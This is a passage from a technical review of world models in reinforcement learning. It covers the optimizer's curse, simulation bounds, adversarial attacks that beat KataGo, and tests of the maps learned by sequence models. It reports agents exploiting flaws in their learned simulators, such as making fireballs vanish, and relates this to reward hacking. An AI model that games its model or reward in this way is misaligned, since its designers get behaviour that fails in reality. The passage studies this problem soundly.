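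Critics often object that worst-case rules make an agent too cautious. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback of such a rule in terms of regret, the shortfall against an agent that knows the true world. Their agent chooses repeatedly between two arms. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7, and the other gives 1 point with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-looking arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability for it.

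| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a very wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When the world was almost always safe, its median regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

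Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior. It doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from the hypotheses, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve. Aryal and colleagues have so far built the agent only for small problems in which its actions do not change the state of the world.

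## Planners that seek out the errors in their own models

A merged model can fail because conditions change, as when a warehouse switches to rough boxes. A planner can cause a similar failure even when conditions stay the same, because it chooses which of the model's predictions to act on. It compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. Some plans rank highly because they are good, and others because the model overestimates them. The chosen plan is therefore more likely than an average plan to be overestimated, even if the model's errors average to zero.

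### Choosing the best of several estimates

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes on its page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly 0. The estimate of each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. In general, if $V_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the value of option $i$, then

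$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i V_i\right] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i]$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning. A decision that looks best on the data used to choose it tends to do worse on new data.

The three options are equally good, so the person who chooses is disappointed but loses nothing. Losses arise when the model is more accurate about some plans than others. Suppose a planner has one familiar plan worth 1, which its model values correctly. It also considers some unfamiliar plans, all worth 0, and the model's estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

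| Unfamiliar plans considered | Average predicted value of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

As the planner considers more plans, it expects more and gets less. The model is equally accurate in every row.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, defines the size of the effect in three ways. One compares the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, and another compares it with the true value of the option selected. With ten unfamiliar plans, the first gap is 0.59 and the second is 1.41. The planner loses the difference, 0.82, by choosing the wrong plan.

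The effect is weaker when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in their original paper but confirmed that disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If the familiar plan were worth 4, a hundred unfamiliar plans would mislead the planner only about 0.3% of the time.

### An agent that cheated in its own simulation

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of a video game based on Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

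In "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller to survive as long as possible in the simulation that these predictions produced.

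In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the predictive network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They believed this made flaws easier to find.

They responded by using a setting called temperature to make the simulation more random. The table shows average survival times for agents trained at different temperatures.

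| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost the maximum in the simulation but did no better than random play in the real game. However, the lowest setting is a poor example of exploitation. According to the longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), the simulated monsters failed to shoot at that setting no matter what the agent did, so the agent didn't need to find a flaw. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer example because whether they disappeared depended on how the agent moved.

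At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in the simulation, which had become harder than the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found this setting by testing the agents in the real game. A designer could not have found it from the simulated scores, because they keep falling as the temperature rises.

### Longer searches and worse plans

A planner can also run into its model's errors during a single search. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) showed this with publicly released world models that predict how a scene will look after a series of actions. One task, Wall, requires an agent to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally repeats this 30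 times.

The researchers carried out the plan the planner had reached after each iteration. On 148 Wall problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems within its first 30 iterations, but its plan after the 30th failed on 64 of these.

They also measured how much of the predicted cost difference between candidate plans was real. At iteration 10, on average 85% of that difference carried over to the true cost. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of model error. Poker solvers behaved similarly in limit hold'em. Further computation kept improving a strategy in the simplified game after the strategy had begun to get worse in the full game.

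Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by finding plans with oversized actions. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, 82% of the final plans succeeded.

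Not every planner had this problem. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Planning again after carrying out part of a plan also helps. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, and with a second plan it solved 88% of the problems.

Planners that learn from experience in a fixed world model can learn the same kind of error. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers trained a network to plan for a robot arm that moves a cube. When a grasp missed the cube, one of the world models still predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Better search could not correct this error, but retraining the model on failed attempts helped.

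### What the simulation lemma bounds

A model that is accurate enough everywhere cannot badly overestimate any plan. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, makes this precise by comparing a policy's value in the model with its value in the real environment.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's expected reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the true value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is its value in the model, then

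$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this is often far too pessimistic. It assumes that another $\delta$ of the probability can go astray at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. In fact, at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps. Using this, they prove that

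$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and give an example in which the error is exactly this large.

Suppose the rewards are correct and $\delta$ is 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible total reward is 10, the original bound is 0.90, and the best possible bound is 0.83. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is 100, and the bounds are 99 and about 50. The original bound then rules out almost no error, and even the best possible bound allows the estimate to be wrong by about half the highest possible total.

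A planner uses the model to choose between policies, so its loss depends on two errors. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real environment and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the model. Then, for every state,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \left(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right)$$

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the best policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the chosen one. The inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ in the model. The planner can therefore lose at most twice the bound on the model's error for a single policy. The optimizer's curse concerns the second bracket, because the planner selects for policies that the model overestimates.

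The guarantee depends on $\delta$, which must cover every state and action, including those that rarely or never occur in the training data. Tests on recorded data usually measure average error instead. The model for Wall had normal error on its validation data, but the planner still found actions for which the model's predictions were badly wrong.

### Models that predict only what matters for value

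A robot that has to reach a door doesn't need to predict the pattern on the wallpaper. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should concentrate on what affects the values used in planning. They define this in terms of the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of each state and looks one step ahead:

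$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ selects in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if it gives the same result as the environment for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. Adding policies or functions rules out more models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains.

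*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement that more models can meet. A model only has to give each policy its correct total value. Many imperfect models can do this for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. The best policy in any such model is also optimal in the real environment.

This guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about even one deterministic policy. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner will choose a different one. An environment with 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies, so training data will normally come from only a small fraction of them.

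*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters in practice. MuZero is a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching in a model. The model predicts rewards, values and promising actions, but not what the board or screen will look like. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

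The models predicted rewards accurately over a few steps, but their errors grew with the length of the prediction, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much a planner can improve, because the model may not predict higher rewards for a better policy.

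MuZero normally searches mainly among actions that its policy network already favours. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance so that the search treated all actions equally. Searching the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than the same search in an exact model. They conclude that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

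The experiments measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so they do not show that the search favoured overestimated plans in particular. They also replaced MuZero's usual way of valuing distant positions with random play, to isolate the model's contribution. The guidance also has a drawback. *SAFER* (2026) notes, in connection with self-driving cars, that a planner that stays where its model is reliable misses any improvement available elsewhere.

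### A theorem about reversed rankings

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a policy's value can be. But a planner needs its model to rank policies correctly, and it can do that even if all the values are too high. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

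$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Here, "exploitable" means only that the two models rank two policies differently. This differs from exploitability in games, which measures how much a strategy can lose to an opponent.

The main theorem assumes that the two models are non-trivial (neither gives every policy the same value) and non-equivalent (they do not rank all policies the same way). If the available policies include some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, the models always rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

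Two rankings can differ without putting any two policies in opposite orders. For example, one model might rate two policies equally while the other rates the first higher. The theorem shows that such ties cannot be the only differences when small changes of policy are possible, so its conclusion does more than restate its assumption.

The proof compares the gradients of the two value functions, which measure how each value responds to small changes in the policy. Suppose a policy depends on two probabilities, $p$ and $q$. In the model, raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the policy's value, and raising $q$ by 0.01 adds 0.01. In the real environment, the two effects are swapped. Raising either probability increases both values. But raising $p$ by 0.01 and lowering $q$ by 0.01 increases the value by 0.01 in the model and reduces it by 0.01 in the real environment, so the old and new policies are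 a reversed pair.

Such a change exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. The only other possibility is that they point in the same direction throughout a region of policies. Because value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, the gradients would then point in the same direction everywhere. The two models would therefore rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption that they are not equivalent.

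Restricting the planner to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem still applies if the planner considers only policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

### How this differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system optimises a reward that differs from what its designers want. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions in one environment, and proved a matching theorem. Their proof does not carry over directly to errors in transition probabilities, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in those probabilities. Probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1, while rewards can be any numbers.

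Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that for every case of model exploitation, some false reward would reverse the ranking of the same two policies even with the correct transitions. The converse is not true. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a left button and the false reward is 1 for pressing a right button, whatever the state. The false reward reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right", but no error about transitions could, because the state has no effect on the reward.

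The results also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Except in a degenerate case, there is always a non-trivial substitute reward that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample to the same claim about transition models. Their counterexample is harmless because every transition model ranks its three policies in the same order, so it shows that the guarantee fails but not that a short list of policies is dangerous.

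### How large the reversal can be

The theorem doesn't establish how much a reversal matters. The two policies could differ in value by a billionth, and a planner might never compare them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety problem. They therefore define a stricter condition, $\varepsilon$-exploitation, which requires the two models to rank the policies in opposite orders, each with a value gap of more than $\varepsilon$.

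A large reversal requires large errors in value. If $B$ is the most by which the two models can disagree about any one policy, adding the two preferences gives at most $2B$. Both can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if $B$ does. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to $\varepsilon$, with correct rewards between 0 and 1, gives the safe horizon:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

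If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than this, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the most the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model error of 0.01 therefore allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

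This relationship assumes the tolerance stays fixed as the total reward grows. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of the highest possible total over a horizon of 11, but only about 1% over a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible total, the same bound gives a much longer safe horizon for accurate models.

| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the total |
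|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 111,112 |

Beyond the safe horizon, a small model error can greatly reduce the reward a planner earns. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show this with an environment that has one state worth 1 per step and a dead end worth nothing. In the model, one action is safe and the other leads to the dead end with probability $\delta$. In reality, the two actions are swapped, so the planner chooses the wrong one. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 101, this 1% error halves the total reward from 101 to 50.5.

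That example is a worst case, and the theory gives no estimate of how often planners meet anything like it. The experiments of Tian and colleagues give a better idea, although their tasks have continuous states and the theorem covers only finite ones. Some planners could no longer solve most of the problems they had solved before, while others still solved all of them.

The safe horizon is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. It rules out cases where one policy is clearly better in the model but clearly worse in reality. But a policy that scores only slightly above the best one in the model might still be much worse in reality. With a tolerance of 1, the bound on the planner's loss is 2, even within the safe horizon. A designer must also know $\delta$ to calculate the horizon. For a learned model, $\delta$ is the largest error in any state, and perhaps nobody has measured it.

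### The planner and the freed player

In the matrix game with rows A and B, gaining the option to play row A lowered the row player's worst-case payoff when the modelled opponent could play only column c. A planner that searches longer is in a similar position, because it chooses from more plans but scores them with the same model.

More freedom is safe for both the row player and the planner if their options are scored correctly. This requires the row player to model its opponent as unrestricted, and the planner to have a model that values every plan correctly. One way to protect a planner is therefore to score each plan by its worst case across all the models that might be true, which treats the environment as an unrestricted opponent.

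The two kinds of failure are discovered in different ways. Row A earns more than row B as long as the opponent plays c, and the row player loses only when the opponent finds column d. This is how poker programs with enormous weaknesses could keep winning tournaments. By contrast, a plan that depends on a disappearing fireball fails as soon as the agent tries it in the real game. Model exploitation needs no adversary, because the planner's own search finds the flaw, but it is also easier to notice when the plan can be tried safely and with little effort.

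## Blind spots found in Go programs and sequence models

A planner can fail even when its model predicts the result of every action perfectly. Programs that play the board game Go contain the exact rules, so they can always work out the position a move leads to. But they must learn from experience which positions are good, and what they learn can be badly wrong for positions they rarely encounter.

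### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network takes a position, gives a probability for each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. The rules determine each new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. Researchers measure the amount of search before each move in visits, roughly the number of positions added to the tree.

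KataGo's network learns from self-play games by predicting the eventual winner and the moves that the search rates best. Search can correct many of the network's mistakes, but only if their consequences appear in the continuations it explores. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the same error may occur at the end of every branch.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacking programs through repeated play against fixed copies of KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The attackers trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

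One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, ending the game, when the attacker was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. A human amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

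This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although the last figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is too slow to be a practical defence.

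The attacker is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more leading programs.

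Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo, like the poker programs that kept winning tournaments, had not played an opponent that was looking for its errors.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo began training on some games that started from positions with such rings, initially 0.08% of its games. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after further training against a May 2023 version of KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

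Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. For the second, they built a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

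| Program attacked | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
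| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The May figures show that 17 months of training on cyclic positions had not removed the problem. They are higher than the December figures, but the two versions faced different attackers, so the increase does not show that KataGo had become weaker.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

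After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time when it used at least 16 visits. But a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Training this attacker took 5% as much computation as training the defended program, including the KataGo network it had started from. The attacker won just 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. The defended program also played worse in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the version of KataGo it had started from.

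Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack but hard to defend against attacks nobody has found yet. Their tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they do not measure how vulnerable later versions are.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from the convolutional network, which might judge whether a group is alive by a local method that works for ordinary groups but fails for large ones. The vision transformer tests this idea directly. It learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, yet it lost to the same kind of attack. At 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues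 also cite 2024 work on a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

Another explanation is that the network saw too few such rings in training, because games between copies of the same program may rarely produce them. Retraining worked against fixed attacks, which supports this explanation. But if the network only needed to see some rings, the nine rounds of training should have been enough, since 18% of the games in each round were against an attacker that used them. Later attacks succeeded by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. The network seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule.

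A third possibility is that the network represents too coarsely what makes a group alive. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th. Retraining on cyclic positions changed the same parts. This shows where the network responds to rings, but not what mistaken rule it applies to them.

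The last two explanations are compatible. If rings are rare in self-play, a network can treat them like ordinary groups with little loss in training, just as a coarse model can merge states that rarely need different actions. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since all the vulnerable programs appear to share it. This could be tested by training an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents, which they suggest but did not try.

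### A test for a consistent map

Sequence models, including language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence without being given explicit rules. Researchers have therefore asked whether good predictions mean that a model has learned how its world is structured. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

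The usual test is whether a sequence model's next prediction is legal, but a model can pass it without any information about the current state. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks one of the columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of all possible states.

Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any series of turns that is legal after one must be legal after the other. Their compression score measures how well a model follows this rule. When the routes lead to different corners or have different destinations, some series of turns must be legal after one but not the other, and their distinction scores measure whether the model identifies these differences.

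Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and one from random walks. The researchers also created detours by randomly replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones.

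| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of true distinctions found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
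| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but when one turn in ten was replaced, it almost never completed a valid route. Testing it only on ordinary trips would not have revealed this failure.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map included streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the map drawn from them was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

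Language models showed similar gaps when given puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often judged different further statements to be possible after each set.

### A good map that the model misreads

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal workings of the random-walk model and disagreed with the earlier conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited this activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location. They could also recover 89% of the streets they tested.

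They traced most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of where the taxi was on this map. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current location weakens, another intersection's pattern can become stronger and lead the model to choose a turn that is illegal at the taxi's actual location. This often happens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct location raised the share of routes without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%.

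Beckmann and colleagues also questioned the compression score. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the model had correctly located the taxi after both routes. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located the taxi correctly almost every time. The score therefore partly measures how difficult the remaining journey is.

Their results support the original conclusion for the models trained on efficient routes. By the same 90% standard, only 12.7% of intersections were identifiable in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the model trained with altered distances. Efficient routes were the best training data for finding short routes, but models trained on them learned the map poorly.

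The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced a method that also trains a model to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues applied their tests to a random-walk model trained this way and recovered 95% of streets, compared with 82% for a conventional model of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained on shortest routes handled detours better when trained to predict several turns at once, but each turn had only a 1% chance of being replaced.

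### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict well using a picture of the world that is of little use for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet so that it could predict the remaining forces.

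Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions and found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

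The same study found that models tended to treat different Othello boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Merging boards this way does little harm when predicting a legal move, but it can matter when counting pieces. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping useful in the taxi model, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does not cause an illegal turn.

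Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

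*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure largely to how it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model no information about which bins were adjacent. The model learned their order only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

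What their model then learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With 100, it accurately represented the shape of the planet's orbit, Kepler's ellipse, but represented the force less well. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less well. The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing the best predictor would have rejected the one that had learned Newton's law.

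### A proof that capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model. So if these experiments show competence without an accurate world model, it is competence at a narrower range of goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the current state, can reach every state from every other, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

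Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ for which

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that cannot both succeed. For example, it might bet that an action will lead to a certain state at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it will do so more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so changing the number 30 and seeing where the agent switches reveals roughly how likely the action is to lead to that state.

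The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities if the agent is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average over a set of tasks.

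### Errors that the theorem allows

The theorem permits large relative errors about rare events. If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by at most 0.075. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the estimate can be wrong by 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent's behaviour may be consistent with the event never happening. If that event is a serious accident, the agent could be highly competent by the theorem's standard and still ignore it.

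The guarantee also depends on the agent being competent at the goals that test each transition. An agent that fails whenever it has to deal with part of the environment may have a completely wrong model of that part. Good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't establish this competence, because those tasks may never involve the difficult states. The shortest-route taxi model was excellent at the trips it had trained for but not competent at trips with detours.

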